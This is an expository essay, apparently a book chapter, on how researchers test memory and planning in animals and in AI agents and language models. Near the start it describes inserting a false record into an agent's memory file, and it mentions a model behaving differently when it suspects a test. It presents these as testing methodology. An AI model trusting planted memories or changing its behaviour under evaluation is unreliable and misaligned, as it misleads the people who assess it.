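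Notes also have weaknesses as evidence. The Hangman experiments showed that a retrieval system cannot return something that was never stored. It can also return a record of something that never happened. If a tester adds the line "Tuesday: sent the contract to the wrong client" to an agent's file, the agent may apologise for a mistake it didn't make. People can acquire false memories too, so this doesn't disqualify the agent, but its statement "I remember sending it" is evidence only of what the file contains. Summaries can cause a different error by merging two meetings into one, which resembles the mistakes that Poncet and colleagues looked for in cuttlefish. To find the source of such an error, the tester has to compare the original events, the saved notes and the final answer.

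### An unexpected question for an agent

To give an AI agent a test like the rats', a tester needs an event with a detail that nobody has marked as important. The tester must remove the full record of the event before asking about that detail, and the agent must not be able to foresee the question when it chooses what to save.

Suppose an agent's job is to compare four hotels and book the cheapest. The tester chooses at random which hotel's page the agent has to open first. The order doesn't matter for the booking. When the job is done, the agent may save up to 150 words of notes for future work. Without the limit, it could save everything. The next day, in a new session, the tester asks the agent which of the four pages it opened first.

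Before asking, she has to delete the old conversation, the reasoning trace, the browser history and any search index that covers them. She should also check the agent's other files, since timestamped price lists it downloaded would reveal the order. The instructions must not mention memory, and the hotels should appear in a new random order in the question. If the agent's notes usually list hotels in the order it opened them, it can get the answer from the notes even if the order isn't stated there. That would be a legitimate way to pass, but the tester needs to know about it.

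She should run a second condition in which the agent learns at the start that the order will matter. This condition corresponds to the expected question in the rats' T-shaped task. If the agent fails here too, the problem is its note-taking or its understanding of the question, and its failure in the surprise condition is not evidence about unplanned memory.

Unlike a rat, an AI agent can do the same job hundreds of times from the same starting point, and the question is a surprise each time because the agent remembers nothing from earlier runs. The tester should still vary the irrelevant detail between runs, because a model may have read about similar experiments during training and might save odd details on purpose if it suspects a test.

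The notes also allow a check that is impossible with animals. Let $s$ be the share of runs in which the saved notes contain the answer. If the agent always uses the notes correctly and otherwise guesses among the four hotels, its accuracy should be

$$A=s+\frac{1-s}{4}$$

If 40 of 100 sets of notes contain the order, the expected accuracy is 55%, with a standard error of at most about five percentage points. A score near 55% means the notes explain the result. A score of 35% would mean the agent often overlooks what it has saved. A score of 80% would mean information is reaching the agent by some other route, and the tester should first check for undeleted files.

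Animal researchers have to infer what a rat has stored from its answer, but a tester can read an AI agent's notes before asking it anything. For the agent, the surprise question then mainly measures how much unneeded detail it tends to write down. This is useful to know because an agent that records only what seems relevant will be a poor source of information when someone later asks how an accident happened, while one that records everything may threaten privacy.

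A more demanding test would check whether having taken part in the event makes any difference to the agent's answers. A person who went to a dinner can usually tell you more about it than someone who has only read her diary. The tester could give the agent's notes to a fresh copy of the same model that never did the job, and compare their answers. With an ordinary agent, the result is predictable once the old session is gone, because the agent and the copy have the same weights and the same file, so they will answer alike apart from random sampling. The agent could do better than the copy only if the event had changed its weights or left some other hidden state behind. DeChant recommends, for safety, that developers keep an agent's memories in a form that people can detach from the rest of the system. If they detach all of them, the agent will know no more about the job than the copy.

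## Testing whether an animal compares options before it acts

When Charles Darwin was deciding whether to marry, he listed the advantages of marrying and of not marrying, and weighed them up. A starling that faces two coloured keys can choose the one that brings food sooner without comparing them. If it has already learned a value for each key, and it responds faster to keys it values more, it will usually peck the better one.

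Good choices are therefore very weak evidence of deliberation. To find out how an animal chooses, experimenters have to look at how long the choice takes, what the animal does when a reward suddenly loses its appeal, and what its brain represents while it hesitates.

### Choosing by the fastest response

Starlings seem to attach a value to each option when they learn about it. *Planning, Memory, and Decision Making*, by Seed, Clayton and colleagues, describes an experiment in which starlings pecked a blue key in sessions when they were hungry, and got food after 15 seconds. In other sessions, when they had already eaten a little, they pecked a red key and got food after 10 seconds. When the experimenters later offered both keys, the birds chose blue, despite the longer wait. The timing of their pecks showed that they knew when each key would deliver food, so they should have pecked red if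 they were comparing the two delays when choosing.

*Darwin's "tug-of-war" vs. starlings' "horse-racing"* (Kacelnik, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2010) explains such choices with the sequential choice model. In this model, a foraging bird usually meets one item of prey at a time and has to decide whether to take it or keep searching. It hesitates less when the item is valuable compared with what else is around. When two items appear together, each triggers its own response, just as it would alone. The bird acts on whichever response is ready first, so the observer never sees the other.

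This leads to a surprising prediction. Suppose a starling that sees only option A responds after either 1 or 3 seconds, equally often, and a starling that sees only option B responds after either 2 or 4 seconds. If both options appear and their response times are independent, four combinations are equally likely:

| Time for A | Time for B | Option the bird chooses | Time the observer records |
|---|---|---|---|
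| 1 second | 2 seconds | A | 1 second |
| 1 second | 4 seconds | A | 1 second |
| 3 seconds | 2 seconds | B | 2 seconds |
| 3 seconds | 4 seconds | A | 3 seconds |

The bird chooses A three times out of four. When it does, it takes 1.67 seconds on average, compared with 2 seconds when A is alone. When it chooses B, it takes 2 seconds, compared with 3 seconds when B is alone. The bird responds faster when choosing than when it has a single option, and the difference is larger for B, the option it likes less, because it chooses B only when its response to B is unusually quick.

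The same reasoning works for any spread of response times. Let $f_A(x)$ be the probability density of a response to A after $x$ seconds when A is alone, and let $F_B(x)$ be the probability that a response to B would have come by then. The probability of choosing A is

$$P(A)=\int_0^\infty f_A(x)\,[1-F_B(x)]\,dx$$

and the response times that the observer records when the bird chooses A have the density

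$$\frac{f_A(x)\,[1-F_B(x)]}{P(A)}$$

The factor $1-F_B(x)$ is the probability that B has not yet won. It can only fall as time passes, so it removes a larger share of A's slow responses than of its fast ones. If the bird instead had to work out which option was better before acting, choosing should normally take longer than responding to a single option. Kacelnik and colleagues call this the tug-of-war model.

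The starlings' response times fit the race model better. In a 2008 experiment by Shapiro and colleagues, starlings responded significantly faster to the poorer of two options when they chose it over the richer one than when it was offered alone, while their times for the richer option hardly changed. Monteiro, Vasconcelos and Kacelnik (2020), in *Choosing fast and simply*, trained nine starlings on six combinations of food and delay. On average, the birds responded at least as fast in choices as they did to single options, and the difference was largest for the options they liked least. They rarely chose a single pellet after a 10-second delay over another option, but when they did, they responded about 25 seconds faster than when it was the only option.

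*Testing cognitive models of decision-making* (Kacelnik, Vasconcelos and Monteiro, 2022) lists four studies in which choices were reliably faster and two in which they were neither faster nor slower. The prediction is hard to test because a bird already responds to its favourite almost as fast as it can, and it seldom chooses the alternative. Still, none of the six studies found the extra time that a slow comparison would need.

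Response times to single options also predicted the birds' choices. In an experiment with four delays, the experimenters compared a bird's latest response time to each option alone and predicted that it would choose the one it had responded to faster. These predictions were right for 84% of choices. Using a weighted average of the last 32 response times raised this to 93%. The higher figure is less impressive than it looks, because averaging over many trials mostly recovers the bird's usual order of preference, and a rule such as "choose the shorter delay" might have predicted many of the same choices.

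Kacelnik and colleagues acknowledge that their data do not rule out every kind of evaluation at the moment of choice. A bird would also respond faster to a pair if seeing two attractive options made it more eager to act. They prefer the race model because it needs no mechanism beyond the one that handles single options. Seed and colleagues note that some other data are hard to reconcile with the model, and Kacelnik's group, on its University of Oxford page, leaves open whether it applies beyond certain experimental procedures.

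An experimenter who wants to use response times should therefore measure them for each option alone as well as for pairs. If choosing between two options takes no longer than responding to one, a simple race between them may be enough to explain the choice. Extra time would be consistent with deliberation, but it could also come from interference between two prepared movements.

### Making the reward unattractive

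Experimenters can exploit the fact that stored values go out of date. A rat that has pressed a lever for pellets hundreds of times may have come to value the lever itself. If the pellets then become disgusting to the rat, the lever's stored value will be out of date until the rat presses and gets a pellet it doesn't want. A rat that connects pressing with the pellets can stop before that happens.

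Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, used this difference in an outcome devaluation test with four stages:

1. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food. They also received another kind that did not depend on pressing.
2. The experimenters gave half of the rats an aversion to the food they had earned, and the others an aversion to the free food. The usual method is to let a rat eat the food and then make it sick with an injection of lithium chloride.
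3. The rats could press the lever again, but pressing no longer produced any food.
4. Finally, the experimenters used the foods as rewards again to check that the two aversions were equally strong.

In the third stage, rats with an aversion to the food they had earned pressed less than rats with an aversion to the free food. Both groups had an equally strong aversion to a food from the experiment, so general sickness or caution cannot explain the difference. The first group pressed less because pressing had earned them the food they now disliked.

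The third stage has to take place without food. If pressing still delivered the disgusting pellets, even a rat with no idea what the lever was for would gradually stop, because each press would have an unpleasant result. *Stimulus control of habits* reports an experiment in which rats with an aversion to sucrose pellets pressed as much as other rats while pressing earned nothing, but pressed less once the pellets returned. If the experimenters had run only the test with pellets, they might have mistaken a habit for a goal-directed action.

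Withholding food also makes every rat press less over time, so the test has to be short and include a comparison group. The experimenter can interpret the difference between the groups as follows:

| Aversion group's pressing without food | Aversion group's pressing once food returns | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Less than the comparison group | Less | The rats expected a food they no longer wanted |
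| The same | Less | The rats pressed out of habit and learned from the unpleasant food |
| The same | The same | The aversion may have been too weak to test anything |

Making a rat less hungry is a gentler way to lower the value of food, but it can produce misleading failures. According to *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, well-fed rats pressed the lever no less than hungry ones unless they had previously eaten the pellets while well fed. They apparently had to learn that pellets are less enjoyable on a full stomach. A rat that hasn't learned this may keep pressing because it still expects to enjoy the food, rather than out of habit.

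Long training often turns an action into a habit, but the number of repetitions isn't the only factor. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* describes experiments in which rats could earn pellets only while a 30-second tone was playing. They still passed the devaluation test after 66 sessions and about 1,054 rewarded presses, whereas rats that could press throughout a session have formed habits after about 360 rewarded presses. Only about half of the tones had brought food. When every tone brought food, rats formed a habit after the same number of rewards. One explanation is that animals stop attending to what they are doing once the result is predictable.

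Having alternative actions may also prevent habits. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* cites an experiment by Kosaki and Dickinson in which rats learned two actions that earned two different foods. Even after extensive training, the rats avoided the action whose food had lost its value. A tester should report how long the training lasted, how reliably actions brought rewards, and how many actions the animal could take, because an animal that fails after one kind of training might well have passed after another.

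Devaluation tests only one of the two requirements for goal-directed action. The other is that the rat responds to a change in the causal link between action and outcome. To test this, an experimenter can give the rat as much food when it does not press as when it does. A rat that understands that pressing no longer affects how much food it gets should press less.

Even a rat that meets both requirements may not have deliberated. The rat in the 1981 experiment had only one lever, so it could have thought of the pellet, felt disgust and held back without considering any alternative. De Wit and Dickinson (2009), in *Associative theories of goal-directed behaviour*, discuss how learned links could produce such behaviour. If thinking of pressing brings the pellet to mind, and the pellet now seems disgusting, the rat will be less inclined to press. This explanation is associative, but it also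 describes a simple way to evaluate an action by its expected outcome. Passing the test therefore rules out a habit that ignores the outcome, but not association.

Seed and colleagues propose an experiment that would connect this test with working memory. A rat could press the lever during the delay of a memory test, while it had to remember a sample. If remembering the sample disrupted goal-directed pressing but not habitual pressing, this would suggest that goal-directed action takes effort that habit does not.

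### The two-step task

In the two-step task, an animal chooses between two options, and planning and habit lead to different choices even though the reward stays just as appealing. In *Dorsal hippocampus contributes to model-based planning*, Miller, Botvinick and Brody (2017) adapted the task for rats from research on people. They define planning as choosing an action using an internal model of its likely outcomes.

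In *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice*, a thirsty rat pokes its nose into either the left or the right choice port, and one of two outcome ports then opens.

For some rats, choosing left opens the left outcome port 80% of the time and the right one 20%, while choosing right does the reverse. The rat then pokes the open port. At any given time, one outcome port gives water on 80% of visits and the other on 20%, and these probabilities swap at unpredictable moments.

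Trials with an unusual transition help distinguish planning from habit. Suppose the rat chooses left, which usually opens the left outcome port, but this time the right port opens and the rat gets water there. A habit learner becomes more likely to choose left again, because that choice was followed by water. A planner concludes that the right port is probably the better source of water and switches to the choice that usually opens it.

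To put numbers on this, assume that the rat begins with no preference and gives each outcome port a 50% chance of water. After the trial, the planner raises its estimate for the right outcome port to 60%. The chance of water after each choice is then

$$\text{left: }0.8\times0.5+0.2\times0.6=0.52$$

$$\text{right: }0.8\times0.6+0.2\times0.5=0.58$$

so it leans towards the right. The habit learner ignores the outcome ports and raises the value of choosing left from 0.5 to 0.6, while the value of choosing right stays at 0.5. The four possible results of choosing left push the two kinds of learner in these directions:

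| After choosing left | Planner leans towards | Habit learner leans towards |
|---|---|---|
| Usual port, water | Left | Left |
| Usual port, no water | Right | Right |
| Unusual port, water | Right | Left |
| Unusual port, no water | Left | Right |

A single trial can't show which strategy an animal is using, because neither kind of learner follows its preference every time. Experimenters therefore run many trials and fit mathematical models of both strategies to the whole sequence of choices. Miller and colleagues found that their rats mostly behaved like planners. *The Importance of Common Currency Tasks in Translational Psychiatry* reports that the rats' choices showed less planning when the researchers temporarily silenced either the dorsal hippocampus or the orbitofrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain.

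A rat could behave like a planner without predicting anything. After long training, it could learn a rule for each combination of port and result, such as "after water on the right, choose right", and these rules would make it switch correctly after an unusual transition. Akam and colleagues raised this kind of problem in 2015, and it is serious for rats because they need far more practice than people. A useful control would be to reverse the transitions, so that choosing left now usually opens the right outcome port. A planner should adapt once it notices the new pattern, while a rat following the old rules would keep choosing wrongly until it learned new rules from its rewards.

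The timing of the calculation is also uncertain. A rat could use its knowledge of the transitions as soon as it gets water, raise the stored value of the appropriate choice port, and then follow that value on the next trial. It would have used an internal model without comparing the options before acting. *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice* makes a similar distinction between learning and choice. Silencing a brain area can make choices look less planned by impairing learning from outcomes, even if the area plays no part in the choice itself.

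Failing the two-step task is also weak evidence against planning. In *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* (2025), neither patients with brain damage nor healthy volunteers showed signs of planning on this task, although all groups chose better than chance. In a harder task, the board game Four-in-a-Row, patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex searched less far ahead than the other groups. The healthy volunteers could presumably plan, but the two-step task did not lead them to do so.

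Practical details of a test can also hide planning. *Deliberation and Procedural Automation on a Two-Step Task for Rats* describes a version of the task in which four possible end states shared two physical locations. Some rats may have confused these states, and a rat can't plan a route to the right state if it doesn't know which one it is in.

### Pausing and looking both ways

Rats sometimes stop at a fork in a maze and turn their heads towards one path, then the other, before setting off. In the 1930s, the psychologists Karl Muenzinger and Edward Tolman called this vicarious trial and error, because the rat seemed to try out the paths without walking down them. Rats do it more while they are learning or when the rewards have changed, and less once a route has become routine. We would expect this pattern if rats were comparing the paths, but an undecided rat might also turn its head because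 one path attracts it, then the other.

Recordings from the hippocampus give better evidence of what happens during the pause. Many neurons there fire mainly when the rat is in a particular place. Once an experimenter has recorded where each neuron fires as the rat runs through the maze, they can use the pattern of firing to work out which place it represents. Adam Johnson and David Redish did this in 2007 and found that while a rat paused at a choice point, the firing briefly represented places ahead of it, first along one path and then along the other.

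These sweeps are the closest match in animals to the definition of deliberation, since the brain represents the options one after another before the animal acts. But a comparison must also involve the value of what lies at the end of each path. In 2009, Matthijs van der Meer and Redish reported that neurons in the ventral striatum that responded to rewards also became active at the choice point, before the rat reached any food. This fits the idea that the rat evaluates the paths it represents, but does not show that the evaluation determines where the rat goes.

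Experimenters have to interfere with the pauses and sweeps to find out what they depend on. Brandy Schmidt and colleagues (2019) used a drug to disrupt the medial prefrontal cortex of rats that were deciding whether to wait for food. The rats paused to look back and forth less often, and their hippocampus produced fewer and poorer forward sweeps. This suggests that the prefrontal cortex helps to start the process. Because the drug affected a whole brain area, it is unclear whether losing the sweeps would by itself change a rat's choices. A more convincing experiment would interrupt a sweep down one path and test whether the rat became worse at judging that path in particular.

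Some goal-directed behaviour does not require the hippocampus. Damage to it has had little effect on whether rats pass outcome devaluation tests with a lever, but silencing it made their choices on the two-step task look less planned. This may be because rats need the hippocampus to work through a sequence of places or events, but not to connect one lever with one food. If so, passing a devaluation test would be poor evidence that an animal can run through several possible futures, an ability the recordings seem to show.

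### Apes that save tools

Some animals prepare for needs they don't yet have, but they may do so by instinct. A squirrel that has eaten its fill, for example, still hides acorns. To show that an animal plans, an experimenter therefore needs a situation in which neither instinct nor a previous reward would lead it to the right action.

In 2006, Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call tested whether bonobos and orangutans would save a tool for later use. The apes first learned to get food out of an apparatus with a tool. The experimenters then blocked the apparatus and let each ape choose from several suitable and unsuitable tools before it left the room. When the ape returned an hour later, the apparatus was open, but the ape could get the food only if it had taken a suitable tool and brought it back. The apes took suitable tools more often than chance would predict, and some also succeeded after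 an overnight wait of 14 hours.

The apes had already used the tools to get food, so they may have taken the tools because they liked them. The experimenters tried to check this by rewarding apes for bringing back a tool when there was no apparatus to use it on, and the apes did less well. This is evidence against the idea that they simply liked the tools, but the two conditions also differed in what the apes could see and had learned to expect. Seed and colleagues thought researchers needed to know more about how hungry the apes were, how much they valued the tools, and whether that value spread to similar-looking objects.

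A well-known case from a zoo has the same difficulty. For about a decade, workers at Furuvik Zoo in Sweden watched a chimpanzee called Santino collect stones while calm and later throw them at visitors during outbursts. *Planning primates*, a thesis on foresight in apes, acknowledges the workers' observations as the basis of a widely reported study. The behaviour is striking because Santino gathered the stones well before he seemed to need them, but nobody controlled what he had learned from earlier outbursts.

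### Jays that store breakfast

Caroline Raby and colleagues tested whether western scrub jays could provide for the next morning. The birds learned that one compartment offered peanuts for breakfast and another offered dog kibble. One evening, the experimenters unexpectedly let them store both foods. The jays tended to put kibble in the peanut compartment and peanuts in the kibble compartment, as if to ensure a varied breakfast in either place. They had never stored food there before, so they could not have learned to do this from past results.

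Sara Shettleworth pointed out in 2007 that the jays may prefer to spread each food around. A bird that avoids storing peanuts where it has already found peanuts would produce the same pattern without thinking about breakfast. Seed and colleagues, who include Clayton, suggest a way to tell these explanations apart. One compartment would offer kibble in the morning and peanuts in the afternoon, while the other would do the reverse. The birds would associate each compartment with both foods, and only a bird that took account of the time of day could store what would be missing at breakfast.

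### Ravens, tools and tokens

Jays store food in the wild, so a specialised instinct may help them succeed at tests that involve storing it. Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath therefore tested five ravens in 2017 on tasks that ravens do not perform in the wild. The birds learned to open a box by dropping a stone-like tool into it. Later, with the box gone, they could choose one object from a tray that held the tool and three useless items, and the box came back 15 minutes after they chose. The ravens picked the tool about 80% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. They did similarly well with a token that they could later exchange for food, and they also succeeded with a 17-hour delay.

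In further trials, the tray also held a small piece of food. The ravens often left the food and took the tool, which would bring them something better later. They were more willing to do so when they could use the tool soon. Kabadayi and Osvath concluded that ravens can control themselves, take account of how far away a future event is, and plan about as well as apes.

Jonathan Redshaw, Alex Taylor and Thomas Suddendorf replied later that year that the ravens may not have thought about the future. Of the items on the tray, only the tool had brought food in training. A raven that had learned to value the tool would pick it whether or not it expected the box to return. Repeated trials made this explanation more likely, since choosing the tool kept leading to food.

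Johan Lind developed this explanation into a computer model in 2018. He relied on conditioned reinforcement, in which an object that regularly leads to food becomes rewarding itself. A simplified version shows how far this can go. Let $v$ be the value of the tool, and let each successful use move it a fifth of the way towards 1, the value of the food in the box:

$$v_{\text{new}}=v+0.2\,(1-v)$$

The tool's value starts at zero and rises to $1-0.8^{10}$, or about 0.89, after ten successful uses, while the useless items stay at zero. The simulated bird will therefore prefer the tool to the useless items and to any snack worth less than 0.89 of the food in the box. It can show this apparent self-control without imagining the future. Making it wait 17 hours before using the tool doesn't affect its choice, which it has already made. Lind's fuller simulations reproduced the main pattern of results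 for both ravens and apes.

Osvath and Kabadayi rejected this interpretation in a 2018 reply, *Contrary to the Gospel, Ravens Do Plan Flexibly*. Their strongest evidence is probably the effect of the delay. If the tool had one fixed value, the ravens should have preferred it to the snack equally often whether they could use it soon or only later. But the value could vary without foresight if something in the room, such as the box itself, signalled that food was near. The result is informative only if the experimenters removed any such cue. Five birds are also too few to settle the matter without replication. *Instinct vs. Insight*, a sceptical book extract in Literary Hub, calls for replication in all such research.

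A better control is to offer several objects that have all earned food, only one of which will be useful next time. Markus Boeckle and colleagues did this with New Caledonian crows in 2020. A crow saw an apparatus with food inside, chose from five objects five minutes later, and got access to the apparatus ten minutes after that. The crows chose the tool that fitted the apparatus they had seen and ignored both a less valued food and tools that had worked elsewhere, so a general liking for useful tools cannot explain their choices.

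The crows could still have made their decision when they saw the apparatus, just as a crow in a delayed matching test can settle on "peck red" before the choice appears. Even then, they would have prepared for something specific, which Lind's simple mechanism does not account for. We cannot tell from their choices whether they imagined using the tool.

Seed and colleagues describe an experiment to test whether jays plan where to store food. The jays would first learn that one food rots after they store it and another ripens. Separately, using a food that does neither, they would learn that they can get food back from one tray after a short delay and from another only after a long one. The experimenters would then offer the rotting and ripening foods with both trays for the first time. A jay that plans should put the rotting food in the short-delay tray and the ripening food in the long-delay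 tray. It could not rely on remembering which pairing of food and tray had worked before, because it would never have recovered either food from either tray.

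## Testing whether an AI system compares options before it acts

We know that a classical planner, such as a program that routes delivery trucks, compares options before it acts, because programmers wrote the search and we can read the code. Developers don't write such a search into a language model. They train the model until it gives good answers, and it may or may not compare options before it responds, just as a rat may or may not compare paths at a fork in a maze.

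A tester can examine whether the system solves planning problems, what it writes before it answers, and what happens inside it. Solving a problem shows that the system can produce a good sequence of actions, but not how it found that sequence. A written reasoning trace may contain a comparison of options, but it is evidence of deliberation only if the answer depends on it. Measurements of the system's internal activity can reveal a step before the system takes it, and changing the activity that represents that step can show whether the system's action depends on it.

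### Stacking blocks under other names

In Blocksworld, a block-stacking problem, the solver has to turn one arrangement of lettered blocks into another. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) lists four actions: pick up a block, put it down, stack it on another block, and unstack it. The solver can hold only one block at a time and cannot lift a block that has another on top.

Suppose C sits on A, B stands alone, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. Finding the shortest plan seems to require looking ahead, because a solver who starts by putting A on B has to take A off again to put B on C. The shortest plan has six actions: unstack C, put it down, pick up B, stack it on C, pick up A, and stack it on B.

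A solver can build the goal towers without comparing any options, by using a simple method. It puts every block on the table and then builds the towers from the bottom up. This always works, takes at most four actions per block, and gives the shortest plan in the example. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) describes tests in which Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, often used this method.

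A model may also have read many solved Blocksworld problems. *PlanBench* (2022), a set of planning tests for language models, therefore includes a disguised version that keeps the logic and changes the words:

| Ordinary meaning | Disguised wording |
|---|---|
| Pick up a block from the table | Attack object |
| Put down a block | Succumb object |
| Stack a block on another | Overcome object from another object |
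| Unstack a block from another | Feast object from another object |
| Nothing is on top of the block | Province object |
| The block is on the table | Planet object |
| The hand is empty | Harmony |
| The hand is holding the block | Pain object |

Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, gave models 600 problems with three to five blocks in both versions. These are the scores without a worked example in the prompt:

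| Model | Ordinary | Disguised |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 34.6% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.6% | 0.8% |
| o1-preview, an early reasoning model | 97.8% | 52.8% |

When Valmeekam and colleagues told GPT-4 how to translate the disguised words back, it still solved only 10% of the problems. o1-preview did far better, but its score fell to 37.3% when random strings replaced the names, and to 23.6% on ordinary problems with 6 to 20 blocks. On 100 problems with impossible goals, it said the goal was impossible 27% of the time and produced a full plan 54% of the time. A solver that checked where its plans led would have rejected those plans.

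These results are now history. Corrêa and colleagues wrote 360 new and much harder problems of eight kinds, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. They checked every plan with a separate program and did not let the models use tools. In the disguised version, random strings replaced all the names:

| System | Ordinary, out of 360 | Disguised, out of 360 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
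| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, the best classical planner tested | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning traces show that it consistently recognised four of the eight kinds of disguised problem, including Blocksworld, from their structure alone. But on the four kinds it never recognised, the disguise lowered its score only from 141 to 134, so recognition cannot explain most of its success. Following set recipes may explain more of it, since the models did best on problems with repetitive solutions. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes where a careless push can be impossible to undo, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 of 45 ordinary problems and the classical planner solved 22.

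### The dispute over the Tower of Hanoi

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* that reasoning models failed on large puzzles. The puzzles included the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks this takes at least $2^n-1$ moves, so 31 for five disks and 255 for eight.

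Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the Tower of Hanoi puzzle almost perfectly with five disks but hardly ever with eight or more. Beyond a certain puzzle size, the models wrote shorter reasoning traces, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them the solution procedure did not help. Shojaee and colleagues called the failure on larger puzzles a collapse and took it as a sign of a fundamental limit.

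In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply credited mostly to Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) blamed the models' failures on the experiment. One objection was that long solutions exceed the models' output limit. But at about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 disks, and Lawsen concedes in a corrected version that the models failed well before that. He suggests that the models stopped before they had to. However, Shojaee and colleagues found that with eight disks the first wrong move came at around move 40, and stopping early would not explain a wrong move.

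Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested whether output limits caused the failures by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) likewise concludes that output limits were not the main cause.

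Lawsen was right about another puzzle, River Crossing, in which pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution, yet Shojaee and colleagues had counted the models' answers as failures. They later dropped these cases and pointed out that the models mostly failed from three pairs upward, although the three-pair puzzle can be solved in 11 moves.

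Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested only solvable cases, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably got 100 pairs across the river in a boat for four. The solution repeats one simple pattern, in which two pairs cross and one pair brings the boat back, until everyone is over after 197 crossings. Nobody is ever separated from their own agent, so this pattern can't break the rules. The model had most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where far fewer sequences work, so five pairs with that boat test planning better than 100 pairs with a boat for four.

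The same goes for the Tower of Hanoi. Once the solver knows the standard procedure, every move is fixed and there is nothing to compare. Lawsen found that models could write a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, so they know the procedure, though they may not have worked it out themselves, since many textbooks contain it. This leaves open why they fail to carry it out.

Small slips may be enough. Suppose a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time, independently of the others:

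| Disks | Moves | Chance of no mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that this simple calculation fits real errors poorly, because the errors are not independent. In their model, small inaccuracies in attention build up until they cross a threshold and produce a wrong token. Their formula has two parameters, a noise rate $r$ and the number of directions an error can plausibly take. With two such directions, the accuracy on a task of length $c$ reduces to

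$$a = 1-e^{-1/(rc^2)}$$

If $r$ is 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at length 100 and 22% at length 200. This drop looks like a collapse, although the model works the same way at every length. Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight repetitive tasks with about 200,000 prompts. The formula fitted most results well and failed completely in one case.

Shojaee and colleagues had argued against a similar explanation by showing that the collapse still occurred when they removed the randomness from DeepSeek-R1's output. This rules out unlucky draws as the main cause, but not inaccuracies in attention, which arise before the software draws a token.

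Later work supports the view that long chains of steps are the main difficulty. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that split the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle into small pieces and completed more than a million moves without a mistake. *LEAD* (2026) gives models the best strategy and asks for the position after each move, which lets a tester distinguish badly chosen moves from mistakes in updating the position. The badly chosen moves matter most in a test of deliberation.

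### Unfamiliar games and the program around the model

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive games that avoids well-known puzzles. An agent gets no instructions and has to explore each game, infer its rules and goal, and plan its actions (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*).

An agent that tries out moves internally should need fewer real ones, so the number of actions it takes can be evidence of planning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. The model also wrote down the games' mechanics as logical rules in its own shorthand. These results are much better evidence of planning than a solved Tower of Hanoi, though the model may have needed fewer actions partly because it guessed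 the rules faster.

The scores depend heavily on the harness, the program that connects the model to the game and decides what it can reread. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chose to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* compares the results:

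| Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, high reasoning effort | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, reasoning effort set to none | Provider Adapter | 96.7% |

Many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but both the model and the harness differ between those scores. The fair comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown how much the harness matters. In one game, no leading model got past the first level with the official harness, but Sol solved all six levels when the software kept the model's reasoning and condensed the conversation.

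An agent that works out a rule and then forgets it has to discover it again, so a low score may come from poor memory rather than poor planning. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, identifies separating the model's contribution from the harness's as an open problem for the whole field.

Astra scored 96.7% with reasoning effort set to none, but it could still have planned in its notes or in its internal activity. The score therefore doesn't show that it needed little deliberation.

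### Whether the answer depends on the reasoning trace

A reasoning trace can look like a rat's hesitation at a choice point. The model considers one option, turns to another, writes "wait", and goes back to the first. Shojaee and colleagues checked the solutions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried in its traces. On moderately hard puzzles, it usually went through wrong solutions before it found the right one. On easy puzzles, it often found the right one early and then kept exploring wrong ones, which can't have helped it find the answer.

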